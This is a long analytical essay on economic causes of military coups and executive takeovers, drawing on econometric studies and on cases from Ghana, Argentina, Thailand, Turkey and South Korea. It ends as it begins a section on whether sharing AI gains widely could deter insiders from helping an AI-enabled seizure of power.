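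Houle and Bodea's data have a serious weakness. Their record of coups starts in 1960, but they measured inequality from the Afrobarometer, which began in 1999, and the Demographic and Health Surveys, which began in the 1980s. Later incomes must therefore stand in for those of the early decades. A group that seized power in 1970 may have become richer because it held power, so some of the inequality in the surveys could be a result of the coups it is supposed to explain.

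If the finding holds, sharing wealth more equally can make a coup more likely. For example, a programme that evens out incomes within a poor northern group but leaves it far behind the south would remove one obstacle to northerners acting together.

### When a government changes the rules

Redistribution also creates losers, some of whom may have allies in the army. In *Policy Change and Coups* (2015), the political scientists Hiroi and Omori argue that when a government changes its policies sharply, the part of the elite that stands to lose will back a coup to prevent or limit its losses, especially where incomes are very unequal or wealth is "asset-specific", meaning hard to move or to use for anything else. For example, a landowner has more reason than a banker to fight a new tax, because the banker can send his money abroad but the landowner can't move his fields.

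Hiroi and Omori found that the risk of a coup rises considerably during a major policy change in countries with very unequal incomes, and in those that depend on oil, mining or farming. Governments often change policy because the economy is already in trouble, so that trouble may explain some of the extra risk. Still, the result fits Meyersson's finding that coups against elected governments tend to reverse economic reforms.

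Houle's results suggest that a more equal country is safer from coups in the long run, but Hiroi and Omori's suggest that a government that tries to reduce inequality quickly will be in more danger while it does so. Landowners and mine owners make up a tiny share of the population, so average income would barely reflect their losses.

### Buying off the army

A government that can't satisfy everyone might concentrate on satisfying its soldiers. Collier and Hoeffler examined whether this works, and their model in *Grand Extortion* shows why the answer may differ between countries.

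An army protects a government against foreign enemies and rebels, but each additional officer is also one more person who might lead a coup. The government therefore chooses its military budget, M, to make the following as large as possible (in a simplified version that leaves out scaling constants):

bM − (c/2)M² − rM − M

The first two terms are the value of protection, which grows more slowly as the budget rises. The third is the danger from the officers, where r is the underlying risk of a coup per unit of spending, weighted by how much the government fears one. The last is the other spending the government gives up. The best budget is (b − 1 − r) / c, so a government that has more to fear from its officers should spend less on them.

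Officers can respond with a threat. They demand that the budget rise by a fraction t, and otherwise they will raise the risk of a coup by a fraction z. The government gives in if refusing would cost it more than overspending. The most that officers can get is the t that satisfies

(z − t) × r = M × c × t² / 2

If the government doesn't give in, it may purge the officers who made the threat. Officers make a threat only if the budget increase they can get is worth more to them than their expected loss from a purge. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, b is 11, c is 1, the officers threaten to double the risk of a coup, and their expected loss from a purge equals the value of a 20 percent budget increase.

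| Underlying risk (r) | Budget without a threat | Largest increase the government would accept | Do officers threaten? | Final budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 13% | No | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 18% | No | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 28% | Yes | 12.1 |
| 1.0 | 9.0 | 37% | Yes | 12.4 |

A higher risk of a coup leads to a smaller military budget in countries where that risk is low, but to a larger one where it is high, because there the army extorts money by threatening a coup. Researchers can look for this difference in the data.

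### Where paying works

Collier and Hoeffler used a worldwide list of successful coups and a detailed list of African events from 1960 to 2001, which includes 145 plots that went no further, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups. Because the risk of a coup may also affect military spending, they used two instrumental variables for spending: the military budgets of neighbouring countries and the end of the Cold War. Neighbours' budgets are an imperfect instrument, because violence in a region may lead to both large armies and coups.

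Worldwide, governments that faced a higher risk of a coup spent less on their armies and had fewer soldiers for a given budget. When Collier and Hoeffler allowed the relationship to change direction, spending fell as risk rose to about 9 percent a year, then increased with risk above that level. Military spending had no significant effect on the risk of a coup in the worldwide data.

In Africa, a higher risk of plots, attempts or successful coups led to more military spending, and more spending made successful coups less likely but had a weaker effect on plots and attempts. Collier and Hoeffler conclude that African governments pay their armies protection money and that the payments work, at least against the most dangerous plotters.

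These results don't quite fit together, because only 5.5 percent of African country-years in the worldwide data had a successful coup, well below the 9 percent at which governments are supposed to start spending more on the army. Either the turning point is lower than Collier and Hoeffler estimate, or African governments spend more for some other reason. They might, for example, be building rival forces, such as a presidential guard, that make it harder for officers to coordinate a coup. Collier and Hoeffler reject this explanation because governments worldwide respond to coup risk by cutting military spending. But a worldwide average can't rule it out for Africa, where the pattern differs.

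Paying the army may also teach officers that threats are profitable. Bove and Nisticò (2014), in *Coups d'état and defense spending*, compared countries that had coups with "synthetic controls", weighted mixtures of similar countries that together followed the same path before the coup. Successful coups usually led to large increases in military spending, except where the coup started a transition to democracy. Failed coups also mostly led to increases, though smaller ones, possibly because surviving rulers wanted to buy off the army. If an army's budget grows even after a failed coup, its officers have one more reason to try again, which may be part of the coup trap.

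Coups are also more likely when military spending is a relatively small share of national income, even when researchers compare each country only with itself over time. This seems to contradict Collier and Hoeffler's worldwide result, but both could be true if resentment builds up over several years, because Collier and Hoeffler's data are yearly. We can't learn much about soldiers' pay from either result, because military budgets also cover equipment, and Collier and Hoeffler note that they couldn't separate the two.

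Higher pay raises an officer's threshold for joining a coup, whereas better equipment does nothing for his standard of living and may make a coup easier to carry out. In the model in *Soldiers or Politicians?* (Leon, 2014), higher military spending helps countries with weak institutions win wars but also makes coups more likely to succeed. In the model, a ruler can avoid coups by strengthening those institutions, but he can then take less for himself.

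The LSE project found that poverty on its own predicted little, but in partly democratic countries, rising poverty and rising military spending were both associated with a higher risk of a coup. Collier and Hoeffler also found that the risk in these countries was about twice as high as in full democracies or full autocracies. The LSE result doesn't show that military spending raised the risk, because a government may increase its military budget in response to an existing danger.

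### Generals and captains want different things

A single figure for the army can also hide disagreements within it. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) collected data on coup leaders, public spending and officers' salaries in the Middle East and North Africa, and analysed coups by senior and junior officers separately.

Giving defence a larger share of public spending and counterbalancing, or setting up rival forces, worked better against elite officers but did little to deter combat officers. Combat officers were less likely to attempt a coup when the government spent more on social services. Allowing more political freedom also reduced coups by combat officers, but it made elite officers more likely to attempt one.

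Captains may care about social spending because their parents and their soldiers' families use the clinics and schools it pays for. They may also see a contented public as a sign that a coup would find little support. Either way, the finding is the best evidence that ordinary people's living standards affect what soldiers do. King's College London's news item about the study, *Dr Eibl Publishes New Article Exploring Coups D'État* (2018), adds that coups by elite officers tend to replace only the leader, while those by combat officers more often change the whole regime. We would expect this if combat officers objected to how the country was run and elite officers mainly wanted a better position within it.

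The region is unusual, however. Coup attempts there fell sharply from the late 1970s, when oil money let many governments spend more on soldiers, schools and police. Because all this spending rose together, it is hard to tell which kind deterred which officers from attempting coups.

Albrecht and Eibl's results may explain why, in the African data, military spending reduced successful coups much more clearly than plots and failed attempts. Coups by elite officers succeed more often than those by combat officers, so military budgets that mainly satisfy generals would prevent the coups most likely to succeed but not most of the others.

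### The favours a ruler can hand out

Many of the people a ruler depends on are civilians. Ministers, party bosses and businessmen often support a government because it gives them contracts, licences and jobs in state companies. Economists call these benefits "rents", meaning income from a privileged position rather than from producing something.

Casper (2017), in *IMF Programs and the Risk of a Coup d'état*, argues that IMF reforms increase the risk of a coup because they reduce a leader's ability to reward his supporters. Countries that borrow from the IMF often have to sell state companies, cut public spending and reorganise their banks. A sold company can no longer provide jobs for the president's allies, and a supervised bank can't lend to them on easy terms.

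He also argues that starting a programme gives the public information, presumably about how much the leader will be able to hand out. This resembles the argument about protests that Casper made with Tyson. A minister may already have suspected that the favours were running out, but when the government signs an IMF agreement, he knows that every other minister has seen the same news, so they can more easily abandon the president together.

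Governments usually ask the IMF for help during a crisis, and crises themselves make coups more likely. A simple comparison of countries with and without IMF programmes may therefore overstate how much of the extra risk comes from lost favours.

If the elite's income matters, sharing it more widely within the elite might protect a ruler or endanger him. *Coups* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, uses selectorate theory, which explains politics by the number of supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator who depends on 500 people can make each of them rich, but a leader who depends on millions of voters can't, so he provides schools and roads that benefit everyone, including his supporters. In between, there are too many supporters to make rich and too few to make good public services worthwhile. According to the article, coups are likely when the number of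 supporters is near the number at which each gets the least. A dictator who slowly widens his circle of supporters could therefore become less safe before he becomes safer.

African rulers seem to share power more widely than their reputation suggests. In *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2013) studied the ethnic backgrounds of cabinet ministers since independence and found that ethnic groups held posts roughly in proportion to their share of the population, even in the most powerful ministries. They argue that fear of coups by insiders and revolutions by outsiders is a major reason. If rulers give more to the groups they fear most, sharing will look less effective at preventing seizures of power in the data than it is, because the most dangerous groups will also be among the best rewarded.

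It also matters which elites get the money. *Rethinking Coup Risk* (2018), by Rabinowitz and Jargowsky, covers 44 sub-Saharan countries from 1960 to 2000. They estimated how likely a government was to be overthrown at each point in its time in office, and found that coups were less likely under policies that supported established rural elites. They argue that buying off city dwellers, a common strategy, makes governments more vulnerable to the army. This conflicts with the lesson one might draw from Gerling's study of droughts, that governments should keep food cheap in the cities. Both could be right if the effect depends on how a government keeps food cheap. Forcing farmers to sell below the market price angers rural leaders, but importing grain during a drought need not.

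### Wealth that goes with the office

Some wealth, such as the royalties from an oil field, goes to whoever controls the state. Secure property rights make other wealth harder to seize, and Gassebner and colleagues found fewer coups where those rights are secure.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether oil causes coups, and Kim found hardly any effect of oil prices. Nordvik (2019), in *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?*, argues that the answer depends on whether the oil is produced on land or at sea. When oil prices changed sharply, coups became more likely in countries that mainly produced on land and less likely in those that mainly produced offshore. Nordvik found the same contrast in an earlier version of the paper (2014), which covered 172 countries from 1900 to 2012. A study that combines both kinds of country may find an average effect near zero even though oil has a strong effect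 in each.

Nordvik thinks that onshore oil leads governments to build up their armies, which can then turn against them. Governments presumably do this because rebels or neighbours can capture an inland oil field much more easily than a platform at sea. His result fits poorly with the view that a larger prize makes coups more likely, because offshore oil also makes the presidency more valuable but goes with fewer coups. Oil money seems to raise the risk of a coup mainly when it also strengthens the people who could seize it.

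Foreign aid also goes to whoever holds office. Collier and Hoeffler estimated that raising aid from the worldwide average of 5.4 percent of national income to the African average of 9.9 percent increases the risk of a coup by 37 percent. Because donors may give more, or less, to unstable countries, Collier and Hoeffler used only the part of aid explained by the main donors' total giving and their geographic, cultural and political closeness to the recipient. The estimate could still be biased if close allies affect coups in other ways, such as by training the army or protecting the president.

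Aid appears to raise the risk of a coup, and so do IMF reforms that limit what a ruler can hand out. These findings are compatible because aid gives plotters more to take, while the reforms give a ruler's supporters less reason to defend him. This evidence suggests that coups would be least likely if supporters kept their incomes whoever was in power and the ruler controlled little worth stealing.

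### Ghana, January 1972

Soldiers, politicians and the public often lose money at the same time, so a single coup can support every theory. Ghana's second successful coup is an example.

The army had overthrown President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 and handed power to an elected government under Kofi Busia in 1969. Busia's government depended on cocoa exports, and cocoa prices fell steeply. With the IMF's encouragement, the government froze wages, raised taxes and cut spending. It also tightened the defence budget and took away some of the officers' allowances. In late December 1971, it devalued the cedi by about 44 percent against the dollar, which made imported goods much more expensive.

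On 13 January 1972, while Busia was in London for medical treatment, Lieutenant Colonel Ignatius Acheampong took power without bloodshed. He was temporarily commanding the brigade around the capital, Accra. He complained that Busia had taken away even the few comforts soldiers had enjoyed under Nkrumah. His government soon reversed part of the devaluation and refused to pay some of Ghana's foreign debts.

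The incomes of soldiers, the elite and the population as a whole had all fallen. Workers were paying more for imports, and the elite had lost some of the advantages of a government that can spend. But Acheampong complained about the army's lost comforts. That complaint seems unlikely to have won public sympathy, so it is fairly good evidence of what officers cared about, though he may have been speaking mainly to other officers, whose support he needed most.

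The timing suggests that the devaluation triggered the coup. Officers had lost their allowances in the months before without acting. The devaluation angered the whole country at once, and the coup came about two weeks later. One plausible account is that the cuts gave Acheampong his motive and the devaluation convinced him that nobody would defend the government. That would fit Singh's interviews with Ghanaian officers, who said they backed the likely winner.

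National income, however, would have been little use for predicting the coup. World Bank figures show Ghana's economy growing by about 5 percent in 1971 and shrinking only in 1972, after the coup. In a table of countries and years, Ghana would appear to have had a healthy economy, then a coup, then a recession. The buying power of wages had changed much more than output had, and so had what officers received from the state.

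A single case can't show how often cuts to officers' benefits lead to coups. Most governments that cut their defence budgets survive. But the 1966 coup followed a similar pattern. Cocoa prices had fallen, and officers resented the money Nkrumah had spent on his own guard regiment.

### Separating the three incomes

National growth has the strongest statistical support of any economic cause of coups, but it doesn't show whose income matters, because a slump reduces both everyone's income and the government's tax revenue. *Grand Extortion* does put its worldwide estimates for several economic and political factors on the same scale. An average country-year in that data had a predicted coup risk of 1.57 percent.

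| Change | Effect on the risk of a successful coup |
|---|---|
| Income per head doubles | Falls by 26% |
| Income per head halves | Rises by 34% |
| Growth is one percentage point higher | Falls by 3.9% |
| Aid rises from the world average to the African average | Rises by 37% |
| President has a fixed limit on his time in office | Falls by about 60% |
| Country had a coup one year earlier | Rises by 164% |
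| Income inequality | No significant effect |
| Military spending, worldwide | No significant effect |
| Military spending, Africa only | Falls significantly as spending rises |

The estimates for aid and term limits come from separate regressions, so comparisons are rough. Doubling everyone's income, which takes decades, lowers coup risk about as much as avoiding a moderate rise in aid. It lowers the risk much less than presidential term limits do, although countries that adopt and keep such limits probably differ in other ways.

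The estimate for income per head is close to Belkin and Schofer's, so higher average income does seem to go with fewer coups. How evenly that income is spread has a much less reliable effect. Houle's result is the main evidence for one, and several other tests found nothing. Houle and Bodea's work suggests that spreading income evenly within one ethnic group can even make coups more likely.

Of the three, soldiers' income has the closest link to coups, because the link appears in different kinds of evidence. Military spending reduced the number of successful coups in Africa and deterred elite officers in the Middle East and North Africa. In Ghana, Acheampong complained about lost benefits. After a successful coup, the army usually gets more money. But the evidence is thin. Much of it comes from two regions, and most of it concerns military budgets, while the theory is about what an officer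 can spend at home. Outside Africa, Collier and Hoeffler found no sign that spending more on the army made governments safer.

The elite's income comes second. Casper's study and the aid estimate both suggest that control over the state's money matters, but neither isolates how much particular supporters gained or lost.

The public's income affects the risk of a coup mostly by influencing soldiers. Junior officers seem to notice whether the government spends money on ordinary people, and hungry or angry crowds can persuade officers that a coup would succeed. A government that looks after only its generals may therefore still face coup attempts by junior officers.

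## Why have prosperous countries still had coups and takeovers?

Argentina in 1976 was richer than any country whose democracy had fallen before, but its armed forces still took power. Since 2000, Thailand has had two coups, Turkey has had a failed one, and a South Korean president has sent troops to parliament. These cases can show what people close to the events were weighing when they joined in or held back, but not how much protection income gives on average, because the four countries were chosen for having had such events.

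| Case | Income per head (1985 prices) | Economic growth the year before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, March 1976 | $6,055 | About 0% | Coup succeeded |
| Thailand, September 2006 | $4,000–5,000 | 4% | Coup succeeded |
| Thailand, May 2014 | About $7,000 | 3% | Coup succeeded |
| Turkey, July 2016 | About $9,000 | 6% | Coup failed |
| South Korea, December 2024 | About $20,000 | 1.5% | Martial law lasted six hours |

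The incomes are rough conversions into the same prices as Przeworski's $6,055 threshold. Only South Korea was rich by the standards of its time.

### Argentina, 1976

Argentina had a fairly high income before its 1976 coup, but its economy was in serious trouble. Output did not grow in 1975, prices more than quadrupled during the year, and strikes spread while the army fought guerrillas. The coup is therefore an exception to the pattern that richer countries have fewer coups, but it fits the pattern that coups are more likely when growth is weak.

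On 24 March 1976, the commanders of Argentina's army, navy and air force acted together to overthrow President Isabel Perón. Officers diverted her helicopter and arrested her, and no unit fought for her. Three months earlier, part of the air force had rebelled and called on the army commander, General Jorge Videla, to take over, but he did not. Other units stayed in their barracks, and the revolt collapsed. The officers who stayed out in December and went along in March had much the same pay and prospects both times. But in March the orders came from the top of all three services, so each officer could expect the others to obey.

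Argentina's army also intervened in politics repeatedly. Daniel Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) reanalysed a study of 20 Latin American countries from 1945 to 2005 that had found no link between income and the survival of democracy. With Argentina and Uruguay left out, higher income was associated with survival in the other 18 countries. The original study had rated the military in both excluded countries as radical and as favouring dictatorship before each breakdown of democracy. These ratings are not fully independent evidence, because researchers who know that an army later seized power may be quicker to rate it as hostile to democracy. Even so, an army that sees itself as the country's rightful arbiter could plausibly explain why Argentina's relatively high income gave it so little protection.

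### Thailand, 2006 and 2014

Thailand's 2006 coup is harder to blame on the economy. Ulfelder (2010) points out in *Dilemmas of Democratic Consolidation* that it followed several years of solid growth, a peaceful transfer of power between parties and 15 years of elected government, the longest such period in the country's history. But rival protests had also gone on for months, and the Constitutional Court had annulled an election that the main opposition party boycotted.

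The army commander, General Sonthi Boonyaratglin, seized power while Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra was at the United Nations. Thaksin declared a state of emergency by telephone on Thai television and put the supreme commander, General Ruengroj Mahasaranond, in charge of enforcing it. The broadcast was cut short, and Ruengroj became an adviser to the junta. Thaksin had few officers left to call on because Sonthi had transferred more than a hundred mid-ranking officers thought loyal to him that summer. The coup leaders said they were acting on behalf of the king, whose endorsement made it harder for any officer to resist.

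In May 2014 Thailand's army commander, General Prayuth Chan-ocha, declared martial law and invited the rival political camps to talks. When the caretaker government refused to resign, he detained the participants and announced that he was taking power. The economy had slowed and then shrank in early 2014, partly because of the protests.

No officer with something to lose seems to have resisted either coup. Ulfelder writes that many citizens apparently welcomed the first. Many of the protesters who helped make the second possible were fairly well-off people in Bangkok, and their leaders wanted an unelected council to replace the government. They feared that politicians backed by a rural majority would keep winning elections. Growth had given them more to protect, and some of them saw the army as the way to protect it.

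Thailand's history also made the 2006 and 2014 coups easier. Every earlier period of democracy there had ended in a military coup, so officers had good reason to expect their colleagues to go along with another.

### Turkey, 2016

Turkey's economy grew by about 6 percent in the year before the 2016 coup attempt, so a slump did not cause it. The government blamed followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, who denied involvement. Officers suspected of belonging to his movement expected a purge that August, which would have given them a motive unrelated to national income.

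The plotters planned to start in the early hours of 16 July but moved several hours earlier after an army major told the intelligence service what was coming. As a result, tanks blocked bridges in Istanbul while people were still awake and could go out to oppose them. The plotters seized the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, but he refused to support them, whereas in 1980 the chief of the general staff had led the coup. The commander of the First Army in Istanbul, General Ümit Dündar, announced on television that only a small group was involved.

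The general staff later said that 8,651 members of the armed forces had taken part, or about 1.5 percent. It had reason to understate the number, but most units clearly stayed out. By the time many officers had to choose, President Erdoğan was free, their senior commander was a hostage and crowds were in the streets, so even poorly paid officers had good reason not to join.

Prosperity may have helped bring out the crowds that opposed the coup, since many of the people in them had done well under Erdoğan. But they also had religious and party loyalties, and mosques called them into the streets. The opposition parties, whose voters had no such loyalty to him, also denounced the coup. We can't tell from this case how much each of these influences mattered.

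Turkey's elected government survived the 2016 coup attempt, but resistance to the coup did not preserve democracy. Erdoğan then ruled under a state of emergency for two years, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and won a referendum that gave the presidency much wider authority. One of the databases that Treisman uses dates the end of Turkish democracy to 2018 and attributes it to the leader in office. He also cites a date of 2014, two years before the coup attempt.

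### South Korea, 2024

South Korea was the only one of the four countries that was clearly rich, and its own president started the crisis. On the night of 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, calling his opponents in parliament "anti-state" forces. Troops and police surrounded the National Assembly, but 190 lawmakers got past them. At about 1 a.m. all 190, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. He agreed to lift it about three hours later.

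A few people had prepared the attempt. A Seoul appeals court found that Yoon, defence minister Kim Yong-hyun and military counterintelligence chief Yeo In-hyung had sent drones over North Korea that October to create conditions for martial law (The Straits Times, *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*). Yoon says the flights were a legitimate response to North Korean provocations.

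Most ministers learned of the plan that evening. Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office, and several testified that he told them his decision and did not ask for their views. Han Duck-soo, then prime minister, testified that he tried to talk Yoon out of it, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. But Yoon did not need the ministers' support. The Supreme Court majority in Han's case concluded that a cabinet meeting could not have constrained Yoon, who went on television as soon as enough ministers had arrived.

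After President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, some soldiers refused or delayed orders. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces, told parliament a week later that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the door at the National Assembly and drag out the people inside. Kwak said he and his commander at the scene discussed the order and decided against it because many people would be hurt and the soldiers would later be treated as criminals. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the command that defends the capital, told the Constitutional Court that he received a similar order and instructed reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. Another colonel in that command testified that he held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody had explained the purpose of the flight. They landed about 40 minutes late, which gave lawmakers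 time to gather.

These officers cited the law, harm to civilians and missing paperwork as their reasons, and none cited pay or the economy. They spoke after the attempt had failed, and some were in legal danger, so they had reason to describe themselves as reluctant. But their accounts fit what happened, since troops with rifles faced unarmed staff and lawmakers and did not shoot. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively.

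South Koreans remembered the last period of martial law, in 1980, when soldiers killed protesters in Gwangju. Courts later convicted two former presidents for their roles in the killings and in the 1979 mutiny that preceded them. South Korean officers in 2024 therefore knew that even a successful seizure of power could end in prison, whereas Thai officers had little reason to expect this.

Prosperity may still have helped indirectly. Treisman cites research suggesting that educated and well-connected citizens are better able to watch and resist their rulers. Thousands of people reached the Assembly that night, and politicians broadcast from their phones as they climbed the fence. If growth made this possible, it did so over decades by changing what the public could do, rather than by raising officers' incomes.

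### What the Korean courts have decided

By early December 2026, prosecutors had indicted 75 people, 56 of them on insurrection charges, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. The table gives the main outcomes, most of which are not final.

| Defendant | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president | Life for leading an insurrection; appeal ruling due in January 2027 |
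| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | 30 years; appeal ruling due in January 2027 |
| Five senior military commanders | 9 to 18 years at first trial |
| Heads of the national and Seoul police | 12 and 10 years at first trial |
| Han Duck-soo, prime minister | 23 years, cut to 15; Supreme Court sent the case back |
| Interior minister | 7 years, raised to 9 on appeal |
| Justice minister | 25 years, cut to 9 on appeal |
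| 15 others charged with insurrection | Acquitted at first trial |

The Supreme Court has upheld a separate seven-year sentence for Yoon for bypassing ministers, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest (Kim Tong-hyung, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that the trial court found the five commanders had sent troops to the Assembly and the election commission and organised teams to arrest politicians. The court sentenced Kwak to nine years, although he said he had refused to go further. The sentences show that senior commanders deployed their men as asked. The hesitation that mattered came later, when soldiers would have had to use force.

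In November 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court narrowed the crime of insurrection. Prosecutors must now prove that a defendant intended to undermine the constitutional order or was at least willing to accept that result, not just that the defendant knew it might happen. The court applied this test to each person separately. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports its finding that former prime minister Han's calling of a cabinet meeting did not prove such an intention.

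These rulings affect what insiders can expect next time. Planners face decades in prison, while people who obeyed without sharing the aim may go free. That is fairer to a conscript or a clerk, but it also makes passive obedience safer. Prosecutors have also charged Colonel Cho and Hong Jang-won with insurrection. Hong, a former deputy head of the intelligence service, had testified that Yoon phoned him to demand arrests and that he did not comply. Their trials began only in November. If courts convict them, future officers may conclude that partial refusal earns little leniency.

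### Does income protect against leaders already in office?

Coup statistics leave out attempts like Yoon's, because he was already in office, so they can't show whether income also protects against presidents.

In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), the political scientist Milan Svolik looked for an age after which a democracy's risk of breakdown falls sharply and stays low. He found one for military coups but not for takeovers by elected leaders.

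His summary for general readers, *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), reports 90 breakdowns of democracy from 1789 to 2008. Of these, 55 came through a military coup, 27 through a takeover by the elected leader, six in civil wars and two in popular uprisings. A new democracy has about a 1 in 33 chance of breaking down each year. After about two decades, the yearly risk falls to 1 in 200 as the danger of a coup recedes. Over 20 years, the first rate amounts to a 46 percent chance of breakdown and the second to about 10 percent.

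South Korea had held free presidential elections for 37 years by 2024, so Svolik's results would suggest that it was past the main danger of a military coup but not of a takeover by its president. Thailand's democracy was only 15 years old in 2006, and Argentina's was less than three in 1976. A democracy's age fits these cases better than its income does, but a handful of cases is weak evidence.

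Svolik found that both coups and takeovers are more likely in poorer countries and in stagnating economies. Coups are most likely in former military dictatorships and were the main threat during the Cold War. Takeovers are more common in new democracies that have rich natural resources or a presidential system.

Treisman's estimates allow a more direct comparison. He used three databases that classify countries as democratic or not: Polity, which goes back to the early 1800s; the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which covers a similar period; and Freedom House, which starts in 1972. The table converts his estimates into the change in risk when income per head doubles.

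| Database | Risk of a coup | Risk of a takeover by the leader in office |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | Falls by 42% | Falls by 33% |
| Lexical Index | Falls by 47% | Falls by 54% |
| Freedom House | Falls by 42% (not significant) | Falls by 26% (not significant) |

Income therefore seems to protect democracies against takeovers by their own leaders about as much as against coups. The protection against takeovers looks weaker than the protection against coups in two databases and stronger in the third, but the margins of error are far too wide to say which is right. Growth also affects both risks. In the Polity data, a seven-point drop raises the risk of a coup by about two-thirds and the risk of a takeover by about half.

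Another of Treisman's tests supports the same conclusion. He estimated a model from data up to 1999, using only income and the strength of the state, and then predicted how many democracies would fail from 2000 to 2018, when leaders in office were ending democracies more often than soldiers were. The model predicted 22 failures in the Polity data, which recorded 22; 30 in the Lexical Index, which recorded 31; and 24 in the Freedom House data, which recorded 22. It did much worse with V-Dem, predicting 19 failures where experts had recorded 40.

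These are forecasts, and Treisman does not claim to have shown that income is the cause. His measure of state strength is so closely correlated with income that he can't easily separate their effects. Countries with honest courts and a professional civil service are usually rich, and those institutions, rather than their wealth, may be what stops a president from seizing power.

### Inequality and slow takeovers

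Income inequality may matter more for takeovers than for coups. *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) notes that studies of the era of military coups disagreed about whether inequality was a key factor. The evidence for this century looks clearer. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article published by the AFT, a teachers' union, reports that income inequality is the main difference between democracies that erode from within and those that hold firm.

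Treisman found no such link. In his models, more unequal democracies were, if anything, slightly less likely to fail, though the estimates were never statistically significant. He counted cases in which a country stopped being a democracy, and his inequality data run only from about 1960 to 2014. The newer research looks at elected leaders weakening courts, the press or elections since 2000, whether or not democracy collapses. Inequality might make voters cynical enough to elect such a leader without determining how far he gets.

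If the newer result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that sharing prosperity widely, rather than increasing it, reduces the danger of someone taking too much power. The link depends on what voters will tolerate, and the result doesn't show that officials in a more equal country are less willing to carry out a leader's orders.

### Why evidence about officers doesn't cover presidents

A president needs much less help to seize power than an officer planning a coup, who has to recruit others in secret while all of them risk prison. Ulfelder argues that what he calls executive coups are easy to carry out because the leader uses powers he already has, such as rewriting rules or putting pressure on election officials. The few people who must act already work together in a party or a government, so they have solved most of the coordination problem that defeats plotters. In Kenya in 2007,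 one of his examples, President Kibaki's government apparently rigged the vote to keep him in office, even though some observers had thought the country had "too much to lose" for its politicians to wreck its democracy.

Officials also face a different choice when an elected leader entrenches himself than they do in a coup. A major has to break the law to join a coup and is safer staying out, whereas a civil servant has to break routine to refuse a president's instruction and may lose his job for it. Much of what the leader does also looks like ordinary politics. Governments redraw districts, appoint judges and restrict protests for good reasons as well as bad, so an official may never receive an instruction he clearly ought to refuse.

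Yoon ordered soldiers to enter parliament at night, on live television, when no emergency was visible. An order that stark made it fairly easy for his subordinates to hesitate. A leader who spends eight years changing the rules never has to give one, which is a reason for caution in treating South Korea as proof that rich countries resist takeovers.

The leader's incentives are different too. An officer weighs ruling the country against his present career, while a president weighs staying in office against losing it, which may mean prosecution as well as retirement. National prosperity makes office more valuable to him, and there is no reason to expect higher pay for officers to restrain him. Higher pay might even help him if the officers credit him for it. The protection Treisman finds against takeovers must come from somewhere else, perhaps from voters, courts or an independent press.

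### How few rich countries there are to learn from

Treisman reports that, foreign occupation aside, no democracy has failed above an income of about $26,000 per head in 2011 prices. The highest-income failures in his databases are Hungary in 2018 at $26,000, Poland in 2016 at $25,000, Malaysia in 2014 at $22,000 and Turkey in 2018 at $19,000. None was a coup; elected governments were responsible. Przeworski's threshold is about $12,700 in the same prices, so the highest income at which a democracy had failed roughly doubled in four decades.

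Those records depend on which dataset is used. Hungary counts as a failure in the Freedom House and V-Dem data. Poland fell out of V-Dem's top category, "liberal democracy", which is not the same as becoming a dictatorship. Treisman rejects the Polity project's decision to stop classing the United States as a democracy in 2020, which he says contradicts the project's own rules. He may well be right, but accepting that entry would more than double the income at which democracies are supposed to be safe, because American income was $55,000 in 2018.

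*How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) argues that recent losses of democracy are not historically unusual. Brownlee and Miao's *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) similarly finds that since 1920, democracies that began to erode have survived more often than they have broken down, and that high development continues to sustain competition between parties. *Global Challenges to Democracy*, a recent overview, describes a vigorous debate over how to measure these changes. Kaufman (2025) agrees that most rich and middle-income democracies have considerable resilience, but points out that such studies leave out many more episodes in which democracy deteriorated without collapsing. Counting only collapses can therefore make rich countries look almost immune even while their leaders are gaining power they should not have.

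South Korea adds one failed attempt in a high-income country. If rich countries stopped only half of all attempts, there would still be a 50 percent chance of seeing one attempt fail, but only about a 3 percent chance of seeing five fail in a row. Researchers would therefore need at least five straight failures to be reasonably sure that rich countries stop more than half. The attempts would also have to be similar enough to count together, and a president's failed decree and a slow takeover by a ruling party probably are not.

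Nearly all rich democracies are also old, so it is hard to tell whether wealth or age protects them. In the Polity data, 73 percent of democratic breakdowns happened in countries that were poorer than $10,000 per head and had been democratic for less than 20 years. Rich countries with young democracies and poor countries with old ones would be the most informative cases, but there are only a handful of each.

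## Would broadly shared AI gains make insiders less willing to join?

The South Korean officers who hesitated in 2024 cited the law and the danger to civilians, and none mentioned pay. Some writers on AI nevertheless call for benefit-sharing, which means spreading the income or other gains from AI widely. They hope it would help prevent an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group relies on advanced AI to seize power. The idea is that engineers, officials and soldiers who are doing well out of AI would have less reason to help someone take over.

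### Who proposes it, and for what purpose

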